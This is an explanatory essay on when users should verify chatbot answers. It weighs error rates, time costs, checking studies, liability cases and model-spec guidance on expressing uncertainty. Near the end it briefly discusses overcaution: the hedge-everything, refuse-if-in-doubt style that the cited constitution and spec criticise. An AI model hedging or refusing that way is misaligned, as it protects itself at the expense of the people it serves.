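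At first sight, the experiment by Yazan and colleagues suggests that a second AI is a better check than an ordinary web search. People who opened more AI tools, such as other chatbots and AI summaries, got more questions right. People also did better on questions where they sent more messages than usual to the chatbot that had given the first answer.

The evidence that other AI tools help is weak, however. People who tended to consult them scored higher overall, but the same person did no better on the questions where they consulted these tools more. The people who used them more may simply have been better at finding answers. The benefit was also clear only when the first chatbot was right. When it was wrong, the estimated benefit was small and could be due to chance, so other AI tools may have helped people accept right answers more than catch wrong ones.

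The planted errors also made asking again look more useful than it normally is. The researchers got each wrong answer by asking GPT-4.1 the same question repeatedly and keeping a wrong response, even if chatbots usually get that question right. When a participant followed up, the chatbot could search the web again and give a better answer. In ordinary use, the first answer is more likely to be the one the model usually gives, so if it is wrong, asking again will often produce the same mistake.

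### When two AIs disagree

If the patient with back pain pastes her question about ibuprofen into a second chatbot, the question still won't mention her kidneys or her water tablet, so both chatbots could give her the same incomplete answer.

She could still use the second chatbot to decide when to phone the pharmacist. Suppose 1,000 patients each ask two AIs a yes-or-no question. Each AI is wrong 5% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.46. The AIs will disagree in about 51 cases. If those 51 patients phone a pharmacist who always gives the right answer, they will catch about 26 of the first AI's 50 errors, with about a twentieth of the calls needed if everyone phoned. The other 24 patients who got a wrong answer from the first AI will get the same answer from the second, and will probably be more confident in it than if they had asked only once.

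## What checking every important answer would cost a subscriber

People often pay for a chatbot to save time, and every check uses some of the time saved. By the rule given earlier, p × d × L > c, a check is worth making when the loss it prevents on average is greater than its cost.

### What a ten-minute check is worth

Suppose a subscriber values her time at $30 an hour, so a ten-minute check costs her $5. Acting on a wrong answer would cost her $200, and her checks catch 70% of errors. If 5% of such answers are wrong, a check saves her $7 on average (0.05 × 0.7 × $200), so it is worth making. If only 1% are wrong, it saves her $1.40, well below the $5 it costs. She breaks even at an error rate of about 3.6%.

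So she should check this answer if it comes from one chatbot but not if it comes from a more accurate one, although it is equally important in both cases. She should check an answer regardless of which chatbot gave it only when the stakes are high enough. At an error rate of 1%, checking is worth the cost once a mistake would cost her more than about $714.

A check can also do harm, because she may misread a web page and abandon an answer that was right. Let *f* be the chance that a check overturns a right answer, and *M* the loss when it does. The check is then worth making when

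p × d × L − (1 − p) × f × M > c.

With *f* at 3% and *M* at $50, a check at an error rate of 1% still saves $1.40 but does about $1.49 of harm, so even a free check would leave her slightly worse off. At an error rate of 5%, she gains less than 60 cents per check after subtracting the value of her time.

These values of *d* and *f* may be too favourable. In the puzzle experiments, people with a bonus and feedback rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers and 8% of its right ones. If the subscriber did no better and 5% of answers were wrong, a check would gain her about 40 cents before subtracting the value of her time. But those people could not look anything up, and someone with a good source should reject more of the wrong answers and fewer of the right ones.

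### A subscriber's week

Suppose the subscriber gets 60 answers in a week, 20 of them important, and each answer saves her ten minutes, or ten hours in all. Checking the important ones would use up a third of the time she saved if each check took ten minutes, and two thirds if each took twenty.

With twenty-minute checks, she still saves 200 minutes overall. But she would have saved 400 minutes by asking the chatbot only the 40 unimportant questions and doing the important work herself. On important work, the chatbot saves her no time if each check takes ten minutes, and the work takes her longer if each check takes twenty. She may still want its help there if a checked answer is better than what she would have produced alone.

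At $30 an hour, twenty ten-minute checks a week cost a subscriber $100. If her subscription costs $20 a month, she spends about twenty times as much on checking as on the chatbot. At an error rate of 5%, the checks prevent $140 of losses a week. At 1%, they prevent $28, and she has to spend nearly 24 hours making about 143 checks to catch one error.

The table shows how much depends on the length of a check. It keeps *d* at 0.7 and *L* at $200.

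| Time per check | Cost per check | Share of the week's saving used | Break-even error rate | Break-even if 3% of checks overturn a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | $1 | 7% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| 10 minutes | $5 | 33% | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| 20 minutes | $10 | 67% | 7.1% | 8.1% |
| 30 minutes | $15 | 100% | 10.7% | 11.7% |

If asking to see the original source takes two minutes, as Illingworth estimates, each check would be quick. But a two-minute check probably reveals fewer errors than a twenty-minute one. For example, a lawyer who confirms that a case exists but doesn't read it may miss errors in how the answer describes it. The browsing studies and experiments described earlier mostly reported clicks, pages and scores, not how long a check took, so they don't provide measured times to use in place of the assumed ones.

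*The Decision to Verify* cites a finding that about one in four ChatGPT queries involves looking for information. *WildClaims* (Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2025) puts the share at 33.5% in a sample of 3,000 ChatGPT conversations that left out mathematics and programming. At those rates, 15 to 20 of the subscriber's 60 answers would respond to requests for information. However, many such requests are trivial, and some important requests are for writing, such as a letter to a landlord.

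### How often chatbots are wrong

The most useful error rates come from ordinary conversations. When OpenAI tested models on ChatGPT traffic in August 2025, with web browsing on, 4.8% of answers from the slower "thinking" version of GPT-5 contained at least one major incorrect claim, compared with 11.6% for the standard version and 20.6% for the older GPT-4o. If the subscriber's other numbers stay the same, a ten-minute check would be worthwhile at all three error rates.

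A later OpenAI test found major errors in 5.8% of answers from GPT-5.2 Thinking, according to Aigazine. It also found them in 7.3% of answers from GPT-5 Thinking, compared with 4.8% in the earlier test, so the two tests must have differed and their figures don't form a single trend. Another language model graded the answers. Elite Content Marketer's *AI hallucination statistics* reports that the grader in the August 2025 test agreed with human assessors 75% of the time, which leaves considerable doubt about error rates this low.

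OpenAI's system cards for its newer models indicate that *p* has fallen, but they don't give its current value in everyday use. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that GPT-5.6 Sol makes slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that Astra makes substantially fewer than Sol. Both comparisons use conversations in which users had reported a mistake, and OpenAI warns that error rates are much higher in these than in normal use.

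A percentage reduction in errors also doesn't tell a subscriber whether to check answers, because that depends on how many are still wrong. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 Instant* (van Weelie, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model makes 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on high-stakes prompts. The subscriber should keep checking if that took the share of wrong answers from 10% to 4.75%, but if it went from 2% to 0.95%, she had no need to check even before the improvement.

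Tests by outsiders give much higher figures. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) describes a study that put real questions from American voters to seven chatbots and AI search tools. In October 2026, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. Only 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. This figure is closer to *p*, which counts only errors that matter. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated about one time in three and ChatGPT's about one time in ten, though Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of the findings.

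*AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that major AI models failed to give a correct answer to financial questions in 57% of cases. *Study: AI Shopping Assistants Are Wrong 86% of the Time* (Cawley, 2026) describes a test of four leading chatbots on shopping questions. These rates depend heavily on which questions the testers chose and how strictly they marked the answers, so they are poor guides to ordinary use. If they did apply to a subscriber's own questions, she would do better not to ask than to check each answer.

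The error rate also depends on how often a model declines to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two small models from 2025 on a test of factual questions. They were right about equally often (22% and 24%), but the first declined to answer about half the questions and got 26% wrong, while the second nearly always guessed and got 75% wrong.

So no single value of *p* fits all of a subscriber's questions. For everyday use of a good model, a value between 1% and 6% seems plausible, and the break-even point for a ten-minute check falls within that range.

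### Sixteen researchers try to check

The calculation assumes that the subscriber knows which answers are important and can check each one in a fixed time. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) of City St George's, University of London, observed how people check answers in practice. They watched 16 academic researchers use chatbots for half an hour each on tasks from their own work, without telling them beforehand that the study was about checking.

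These people were trained to assess sources and had good reason to care about accuracy. Nine of them said they did not trust chatbots. Even so, some of their checks failed. One researcher asked ChatGPT for sources three times and got invented references in perfect academic format. Two others followed links that led to a missing page or the wrong one. Another threw out a paper because an AI research tool had wrongly labelled it a systematic review.

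Many sources did not support the answer, even though their titles matched the question. The researchers found this out only by opening them, and some then reread their own questions to see whether they had asked for the wrong thing. This can take far longer than two minutes.

The study is small, and most of the participants used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Newer chatbots probably invent fewer references. Participants had to think aloud, and Visani Scozzi and colleagues point out that they could not see most quick decisions not to check. The study is therefore good evidence about how checks go wrong, but not about how often people check.

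### Why important answers are hard to pick out and check

Several of the researchers put off checking until they needed the information for a paper or thesis, so they never had to check what they didn't use. But Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that the moment for checking may never come. People often find out only later that an answer mattered. The patient with back pain might have asked about ibuprofen months earlier on behalf of a friend, when the answer carried no risk for her. If she remembers being told that ibuprofen is fine and takes it without asking again, she never reaches the point at which she would check under the rule.

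A single answer can also contain many claims. *The Decision to Verify* reports, citing Joko and colleagues, that 88% of chatbot answers in information-seeking tasks contain something worth checking, and concludes that users can't realistically verify every response.

Joko and colleagues used language models to pull factual claims out of 7,587 ChatGPT answers and judge which were worth checking. They found an average of 2.9 or 11 per answer, depending on how they extracted the claims. These numbers are probably too high, because people who reviewed a sample of the claims were stricter than the model. Using the human judgments gives about two to eight claims per answer. If each of the subscriber's twenty important answers contains eight claims, she has 160 to check. Spending two minutes on each would take more than five hours, over half the time she saved that week.

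Some of those claims would not matter to her. One answer in the sample was a story about English knights in Japan, which a reader can enjoy without knowing whether samurai had a code of honour in the 14th century. Another was a fake lawsuit, written at the user's request, that cited a law ChatGPT had made up. The user would have needed to check that law before using the text for anything real.

Users may also lack the knowledge or sources to check an answer. The researchers in London often noticed mistakes on subjects they knew well, but those new to a topic often did not check at all. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined Reddit users' accounts of legal advice they got from AI. In most accounts, the users acted on the advice without mentioning any check. Some may have checked without saying so, but people who ask a chatbot about the law often have no lawyer to ask.

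Finally, the subscriber may become less attentive as errors become rare. If she checks 20 answers a week and 1% of them are wrong, she has about a 37% chance of finding no errors in five weeks. She could easily conclude that checking is a waste of time, or keep checking without much care.

One of the London researchers behaved a little like this within half an hour. AI had given her inaccurate quotations before, so she looked up a quotation in the original paper and found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph. She counted it as correct and did not check the next two.

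Checking less as errors become rarer is partly sensible, because each check is worth less, but it becomes a problem when the stakes are high. For a $5,000 decision at a 1% error rate, a careful check with *d* at 0.7 is worth $35. If boredom lowers *d* to 0.3, the check is worth $15 but still takes ten minutes.

It is unclear how much people's attention falls when they use chatbots. In most of the planted-error experiments described earlier, the AI was wrong about half the time, so participants saw errors often. A better test would plant errors in 1% of answers for one group and 20% for another, over several weeks, and compare the share of errors each group catches.

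### The verification-value paradox

AI may speed up work yet leave people no better off overall if they must check everything it produces. Yuvaraj (2025) argues this about lawyers in *The Verification-Value Paradox*. He expects any gain in efficiency to be matched by a greater need for manual checking, which often leaves AI with negligible net value. In an excerpt in Above the Law, he argues that people overrate AI in legal practice because they underestimate the cost of verification.

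He would be right about the subscriber's week if each check took ten minutes, because her important answers save ten minutes each. With five-minute checks, she would keep half the saving. The paradox therefore depends on how long a check takes compared with the time the AI saves, and the two can differ. Programmers, for example, can check some code in seconds by running tests.

Yuvaraj argues that the more people trust AI, the more harm its mistakes do and the more important it becomes to verify its answers. This explains why a check might become more useful with heavier use, but not why each check would take longer. He calls the paradox a hypothesis in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*.

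Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique by a legal practitioner, objects that Yuvaraj has no data on how lawyers spend their time and that lawyers already verify the work of junior colleagues. The second objection is strong. If a lawyer would spend fifteen minutes checking a junior's memo and twenty checking the chatbot's, using the chatbot adds only five minutes of checking.

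A reader who has practised law for more than thirty years replied that AI creates a new kind of work. A lawyer looking for a case that does not exist can't be sure when to stop, a problem that textbook citations don't pose. He also noted that a lawyer has to look for what the AI left out. Free citation lookups have made it much quicker to check whether a case exists, but not to find what is missing.

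Neither side measured how long verification takes, so the dispute remains open. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) takes a more hopeful view of lawyers, arguing that they check AI-written briefs because the consequences of skipping the check are worse than the effort of making it. In terms of the decision rule, *L* is large for lawyers, and the courts have made it larger. But hundreds of lawyers have filed briefs citing invented cases, so not all of them follow the rule.

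Many users complain about the burden of checking. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes interviews that Claude conducted with 80,508 of its users in 159 countries during one week in December 2025. When Claude asked users how AI might develop in ways that conflicted with their values, 26.7% raised unreliability, the most common concern. One American wrote that an assistant that sounds sure but is often wrong creates "a permanent 'fact-check tax.'"

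The 26.7% figure covers complaints about hallucinations, inaccuracy and fake citations, as well as the complaint that checking cancels out the benefit. Anthropic gives no separate figure for that last complaint.

Another interview result is closer to the paradox. Half of the people interviewed mentioned saving time as a benefit of AI, while 18% or 19% worried about losing time because of it. Nearly all of those who worried had experienced this. But they include people whose employers expected more of them, as well as people who spent their time checking.

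The results suggest that most users find AI worth the trouble, but the sample favours that conclusion. People who found that checking took longer than doing the work themselves may have stopped using Claude before Anthropic could interview them. Claude also asked users about their hopes before their concerns, and classified the answers. Nearly half of lawyers had personally run into unreliable AI, yet they were also the most likely of any occupation to say that AI had helped them make better decisions.

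### What payment might change

None of the checking rates discussed so far are broken down by whether users pay. Visani Scozzi and colleagues recorded that five of their 16 participants used the free version of ChatGPT, but did not compare the two groups, which were too small to show much. Anthropic invited everyone with an account to its interviews and doesn't report subscribers' answers separately. The effect of paying on checking therefore mostly has to be inferred.

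A subscriber may expect a product she pays for to be right, and so check it less. She may also feel she has to use it often to get her money's worth. F-Secure found that people who use chatbots for many kinds of tasks check less than people who use them for a few, and subscribers probably tend to use them for many. But someone who pays for a chatbot for her work may know its faults better and have more to lose from them.

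Subscribers may also get a stronger model, though the difference is not always large. Van Weelie notes that free users also got GPT-5.5 Instant when OpenAI made it the default in May 2026. Subscribers may still be able to use the slower models more, and these made fewer major errors than the standard model in OpenAI's 2025 test.

A better model does not necessarily mean fewer mistakes in total. Suppose a free user gets ten important answers a week, of which 4% are wrong, while a subscriber gets twenty, of which 2% are wrong. If neither checks, each acts on 0.4 wrong answers and loses $80 a week on average. But a ten-minute check is worth $5.60 to the free user and only $2.80 to the subscriber, so by the decision rule the free user should check her important answers and the subscriber should not.

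The subscriber's time may also be worth more. At $60 an hour, a ten-minute check costs $10 and is worthwhile only if the error rate is above about 7%. If her mistakes were also more expensive, she would have a stronger reason to check.

To find out whether having a subscription itself changes how often people check answers, a company could give a random group of free users a subscription for a few months and compare their checking rate with that of users who stayed on the free version. That would test the effects of a better model and heavier use. To test whether paying changes people's expectations, some of the group would have to pay for the subscription themselves.

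### Checking some answers and sampling the rest

The best reply to this is that nobody needs to check every important answer. A subscriber can check before she does something she can't undo, such as sending money, signing a lease, taking a medicine or filing a document with a court. She can also check a few other answers at random to learn how reliable the chatbot is.

Answers are worth checking before an irreversible act because *L* is usually larger. If she books the wrong train, she may notice in time and change the ticket for a small fee. If she wires money to the wrong account, she may never get it back.

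Suppose four of the subscriber's twenty important answers lead to actions she can't undo, and a mistake in any of them would cost her $2,000. A mistake in any of the other sixteen would cost $50 to fix. The error rate is 2%, and each check costs $5 and catches 70% of errors.

| What she checks | Cost of checks | Losses prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twenty | $100 | $123 | $23 |
| The four irreversible ones | $20 | $112 | $92 |
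| Three of the four, and one other by mistake | $20 | $85 | $65 |
| One of the four, and three others by mistake | $20 | $30 | $10 |

By checking only the four, she gets about 90% of the benefit with a fifth of the checks. Even if she overlooks one or two of the four, she does better than if she had checked all twenty, but if she overlooks three, she does worse.

*The Decision to Verify* argues that people can't be expected to judge correctly which answers need checking, because they tend to accept answers that fit what they already believe. This is a serious objection to checking only answers that look suspicious. It is a weaker objection to checking before actions that can't be undone, because the subscriber has to judge only whether she can undo what she is about to do, not whether the answer is wrong. She will sometimes misjudge what she can undo, and this approach doesn't help when she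 acts months later on something she half remembers.

It takes a great many random checks to show that errors are rare. If 1% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and every check catches any error, the chance that *n* random checks find no error is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 299. By the statistical *rule of three*, after *n* checks without an error, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. A subscriber needs 300 checks without an error to have that confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

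A subscriber who checks 300 random answers and finds no errors can estimate an upper limit of 1% on the error rate. At ten minutes each, the checks take 50 hours, spread over nearly three years if she does two a week. Finding a single error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. If her checks reveal only 70% of errors, she needs about 430 checks to reach the 1% limit.

The chatbot will have changed long before she finishes. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on how lawyers could justify checking less, says performance is often unstable even within one named version. It argues that a lawyer who can't test a tool on the task at hand must either verify everything or accept significant risk.

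Small samples are still useful for spotting a bad chatbot. If a fifth of the answers are wrong and each check has a 70% chance of catching an error, ten checks have a 78% chance of finding at least one. Thirty checks that find no errors would put the rate of errors she can detect below about 10%. That is enough to rule out a chatbot that gets half of her questions wrong, but not to tell whether she is above or below the break-even point of 3.6%.

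A sample of checked answers also applies only to the kind of question it came from. If the patient with back pain had checked 300 recipes and found no mistakes, she would have learned almost nothing about how accurately the chatbot answers questions about ibuprofen and lisinopril. A five-minute call to the pharmacist about the drugs costs her $2.50 if her time is worth $30 an hour. If the chatbot is wrong 1% of the time and the pharmacist catches nine errors in ten, the call is worth making when avoiding the harm from a wrong answer is worth more than about $280 to her.

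## Who should carry the burden of checking: users, companies or the model itself

Even a subscriber who checks before doing anything she can't undo will accept most AI answers without checking them, and some will be wrong. Under the companies' contracts, she bears the loss. Some courts and lawmakers disagree, and the companies' instructions to their own models don't fully match the terms they give customers.

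### A reader who checked: Walters v. OpenAI

There is a good case for leaving checking to users. They know how much a mistake would hurt them, the companies have warned them, and most say that checking is their own job. A lawsuit in Georgia tested how much those warnings matter legally. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes it as apparently the first to accuse a chatbot of defamation.

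On 3 May 2023, a journalist named Fred Riehl was using ChatGPT, according to a filing in Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025). He wanted a summary of a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against the attorney general of Washington state. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Beats The Charge* reports that he got an inaccurate one after several tries. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) explains that the summary described the lawsuit as a complaint against Mark Walters, a radio host, for fraud and embezzlement. Walters was not a party to the real case, and nobody in it had accused him of anything, according to Ballard Spahr (2024).

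Riehl had reason to doubt the summary. According to the judge's order, ChatGPT responded that it could not open the link he gave it, but later produced a summary anyway. *Walters v. OpenAI*, a short account of the case, reports that he recognised the error, looked at the actual complaint and never published the false claim.

Walters still sued OpenAI. The court refused to dismiss the case in January 2024 despite the warnings, but Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial on 19 May 2025. She found that no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the summary as fact. She wrote that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him that it sometimes gives inaccurate information, as quoted in MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025).

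Mealey's *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (2025) describes her second reason. Walters was a public figure, so he had to prove *actual malice*, but he could not. Actual malice would mean that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was.

OpenAI's law firm, Gibson Dunn, credits the win to both the company's warnings and "red flags" in the conversation. Since Riehl had seen both, the ruling doesn't show whether a footnote under the chat would have been enough on its own. Chatbots can now usually open a link, so a journalist in Riehl's position today would have fewer reasons for doubt.

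The ruling is also weaker support for a general duty on users than it may seem. A defamation claim depends on whether readers would believe a statement about someone else, and Cason treated the warnings as evidence of what Riehl would have believed. She did not have to decide who is liable when a user believes an answer, acts on it and gets hurt. Riehl had a document to check the answer against, and he checked. The patient who takes ibuprofen because a chatbot told her it was fine is in almost the opposite position.

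In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman reads the court's opinion as implying that a company that takes steps against hallucinations cannot have acted with actual malice. He adds that the court rejected the idea that a company is automatically liable for everything its model makes up. Both points help OpenAI, but a trial court's ruling does not bind other courts.

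### Courts and laws that give warnings less weight

In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal held a company responsible for its chatbot's wrong answer in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The chatbot, on the airline's website, had told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. He bought his tickets, and the airline then refused the discount, pointing out that another page of its website gave the correct policy. The tribunal said Air Canada had not explained why customers should have to double-check one part of its website against another, and awarded him about C$650 in damages.

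Moffatt had a stronger case than Walters because he believed the chatbot and lost money. Air Canada also wrote the policy he asked about, so it could get that answer right far more easily than OpenAI can get every answer right. The decision is therefore a better guide for a company's chatbot answering questions about its own fares than for a general chatbot answering questions about medicines.

Other courts have since acted against the makers of general chatbots. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg ordered xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim about how the campaign group Campact is funded. An order like this makes the company responsible for correcting the error, however carefully readers check, but it doesn't compensate anyone.

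In the United States, a company can mostly charge users for a service and disclaim its accuracy in the contract, because sellers may usually offer things "as is". But it can still be penalised for its advertising. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, finalised an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000 for promoting a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human one.

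In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires a business that sells a service to consumers to use reasonable care and skill, and the business can't remove that duty with a disclaimer in its contract. The Act doesn't require every answer to be correct, so a company could test its model thoroughly, meet the standard and still give a patient a wrong answer about ibuprofen.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless, and no contract term can exclude the liability. A court deciding whether a product is defective considers both its warnings and how people can be expected to use it. A company whose own research shows that users rarely check answers would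 find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen people relying on them unchecked.

The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses. The patient might therefore have a claim for damaged kidneys, while the subscriber who wires money to the wrong account would not. Even the patient's claim is uncertain. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled under the old directive that a newspaper was not a defective product, even though it had printed a tip telling readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The new directive also excludes mere information, so courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's answer is information or part of how the software works.

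### Fixing errors once for everyone

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. For errors in AI answers, that is often the company. Suppose a company's customers receive a billion important answers a year, 2% of them are wrong, and acting on a wrong one costs $200 on average. As before, a check costs the user $5 and catches 70% of errors.

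If users checked every one of those answers, they would spend $5 billion to prevent $2.8 billion of losses. If the company halved the error rate instead, it would prevent $2 billion of losses without using any of the users' time, so the improvement would be worth making if it cost less than $2 billion a year.

But the company would not automatically receive that $2 billion. Customers can't see the error rate, so they can't easily reward the company that lowers it. This is the best argument for liability, since a company that pays for some of the losses has a reason to prevent them even when customers can't compare products. Companies still have some reason to improve without liability, and their error rates have fallen.

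Companies, however, usually don't know what an answer will be used for, while the user does. Making companies fully liable for every mistake could also lead them to stop answering health questions, which would most hurt people who can't afford a doctor.

Liability for carelessness would avoid some of this, since a company could defend itself by showing that it had tested the model and corrected known faults. But someone has to define carelessness. Judge Cason compared OpenAI with the rest of its industry, and Goldman warns that such comparisons raise questions that are expensive to answer, including what the industry's standards are and whether a company should have adopted newer, better methods.

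A workable division might therefore hold companies responsible for how often their models are wrong, and users responsible for deciding what to do with an answer when the stakes are unusually high. Users would still have to decide how far to trust a source they can't check.

### When it is rational not to check

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that trusting without checking can be more rational than thinking for oneself. An expert may believe something for good reasons that a layperson could not collect or even follow. The layperson can still have good reasons to think the expert has them, and Hardwig concluded that this is enough to make it rational for her to share the belief. If she insisted on judging the evidence herself, she would usually do worse.

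He pointed out that experts depend on each other in the same way. One example he gave was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work or vouched for all of it. If trusting others were irrational, even the authors could not rationally believe their own result.

The patient with back pain relies on this kind of trust when she phones a pharmacist. She has not read the studies on ibuprofen and could not evaluate them, but by Hardwig's argument she does not need to, because she has good reason to think the pharmacist knows.

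The main reply is that such trust is reasonable only if it depends on how reliable the source is. The pharmacist has passed exams and could lose her licence, but most users have no similar assurance about a chatbot. Without feedback, people in the experiments by Jones and colleagues could not tell a reliable AI from an unreliable one, so their trust gave them no protection against the unreliable one.

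Anthropic accepts both the argument and the reply in its constitution, a document on how Claude should behave. Fortune (2026) reports that the company published it in January 2026 and that Claude uses such principles during training to criticise and revise its own answers. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues write in *Claude's Constitution* that people should be able to depend on trusted sources, such as a good doctor or an encyclopedia, "even if we can't easily verify the relevant information ourselves". But they add that the sources must be reliable and that people's trust must be "suitably responsive to whether this trust is warranted". They want Claude to help create conditions in which people's trust is responsive in this way.

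Under Anthropic's consumer terms, users should not rely on any output without confirming it independently. Claude's constitution describes what Anthropic hopes to achieve, while the terms determine who bears the losses from errors in the meantime. Still, a user who followed the terms could never depend on Claude in the way the constitution describes as healthy.

Users need to know a model's error rates to judge how far to trust it. The most useful figures would cover ordinary conversations, give separate rates for subjects such as medicines and tax, and count only mistakes that could have harmed someone. An outside body would have to measure these rates again for each new model. Users would also need to know how often the model declines to answer, because a model can lower its error rate by answering only easy questions.

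One subscriber would need about 300 ten-minute checks, or 50 hours, to establish that errors are rare on a single subject. An auditor could do this once for everyone. If pharmacists checked 10,000 answers about medicines at the same pace, and 1% were wrong, they would measure the error rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. At $100 an hour, this would cost about $167,000, or 17 cents for each of a million users.

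Users also have reason to consider a source's motives. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), which is mainly about how AI systems should judge sources, argues that it is legitimate to consider why someone is telling you something when you weigh what they say. A user who asks this about the disclaimer under a chatbot's answers may well conclude that it is there for legal reasons. It appears under every answer, so she learns nothing from it about the one she is reading.

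### Answers for people who will not check

Since most answers will go unchecked, it matters how the model writes them. OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. The rule of thumb in the October 2025 version is that the model should mention its uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does (OpenAI, 2025). It should be more explicit when it is less sure and when a mistake would do more harm.

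Those two considerations are *p* and *L* in the condition *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*. The model often has better evidence about *p* than the user does, at least when it has just searched for something and found nothing. The user knows more about *L* and can mention it in the question.

The same version ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a confident wrong one. Hedging a right answer therefore lowers its rank, and a model that hedges everything would do badly by this standard. Askell and colleagues also reject help given in a "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt way". They worry that if they trained Claude always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when this did not serve the person, it might learn to care more about covering itself than about the person's needs.

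Some examples in OpenAI's 2025 version separate what a model can recall from what it should look up. An MD5 hash is a fixed string of characters that a standard formula produces from a piece of text. A model may give the hash of "hello" from memory, because programming tutorials often print it. For "gremlin", it should admit that it isn't sure and recommend a tool that computes the hash. It should search the web for Paraguay's population, since a remembered figure is probably out of date. If a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle, the model should ask for the medicine's name instead of guessing that it is ibuprofen.

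OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec several times. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August update that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false premises. In October OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, which it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another is care, which includes "doing work people can rely on". OpenAI's terms of use, by contrast, require users to evaluate the output before using it.

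Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The ibuprofen question is a fairly hard case, because the usual answer is right for many people and dangerous for some. A chatbot could answer it like this:

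> A few days of ibuprofen is fine for most people. However, I am an AI and can make mistakes. This is not medical advice. Always consult a qualified healthcare professional before taking any medication.

Or it could answer like this:

> It's safest not to take ibuprofen until you have checked whether any of your other medicines is a water tablet (a diuretic). Ibuprofen can harm the kidneys when you take it with lisinopril, and this is more likely if you also take a water tablet, have kidney disease or are older. I looked this up in the official lisinopril label, which I have linked. I also recall that acetaminophen is usually a safer choice with lisinopril, but I have not looked that up. If you read out the names of your tablets to a pharmacist, they can tell you which are diuretics.

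The warning in the first answer would fit any question about medicine, so it gives the patient no particular reason to doubt this answer. The second answer identifies the fact that matters most, which she can check by looking in her bathroom cabinet and phoning the pharmacist. It also helps with an error she could hardly have caught alone, because she did not know her water tablet was relevant. Even if she checks nothing, she knows what could go wrong. But it takes longer to read, and this much detail would be tiresome in a reply about a dinner recipe.

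A specific warning is more helpful the better it distinguishes wrong answers from right ones. Suppose a subscriber gets 1,000 important answers, 20 of which are wrong, and the model flags 60% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. The other numbers are unchanged.

| What she checks | Answers checked | Cost of checks | Losses prevented | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer, because all carry a warning | 1,000 | $5,000 | $2,800 | −$2,200 |
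| Only the flagged answers | 61 | $305 | $1,680 | +$1,375 |
| Nothing | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

About one in five flagged answers is wrong, well above the 3.6% break-even point for a ten-minute check. With a blanket warning, the error rate stays at one in fifty, which is below that point, so she would be right to ignore the warning.

Eight wrong answers would still carry no flag, and the subscriber might trust them more because of that, as people seem to have done when researchers shaded only the doubtful words. The flags may also be less accurate than assumed, since uncertainty marks have not helped people much in experiments so far. Companies could check this by measuring and publishing how often their models' flagged and unflagged answers are wrong.

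It is also uncertain how closely models follow such instructions. In OpenAI's tests, compliance with the Model Spec rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and honesty and transparency were among the areas that improved. These rates cover the whole Spec, so they don't measure how often a model admits uncertainty when it should. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully reflect the October version. Anthropic acknowledges something similar about Claude and its constitution.

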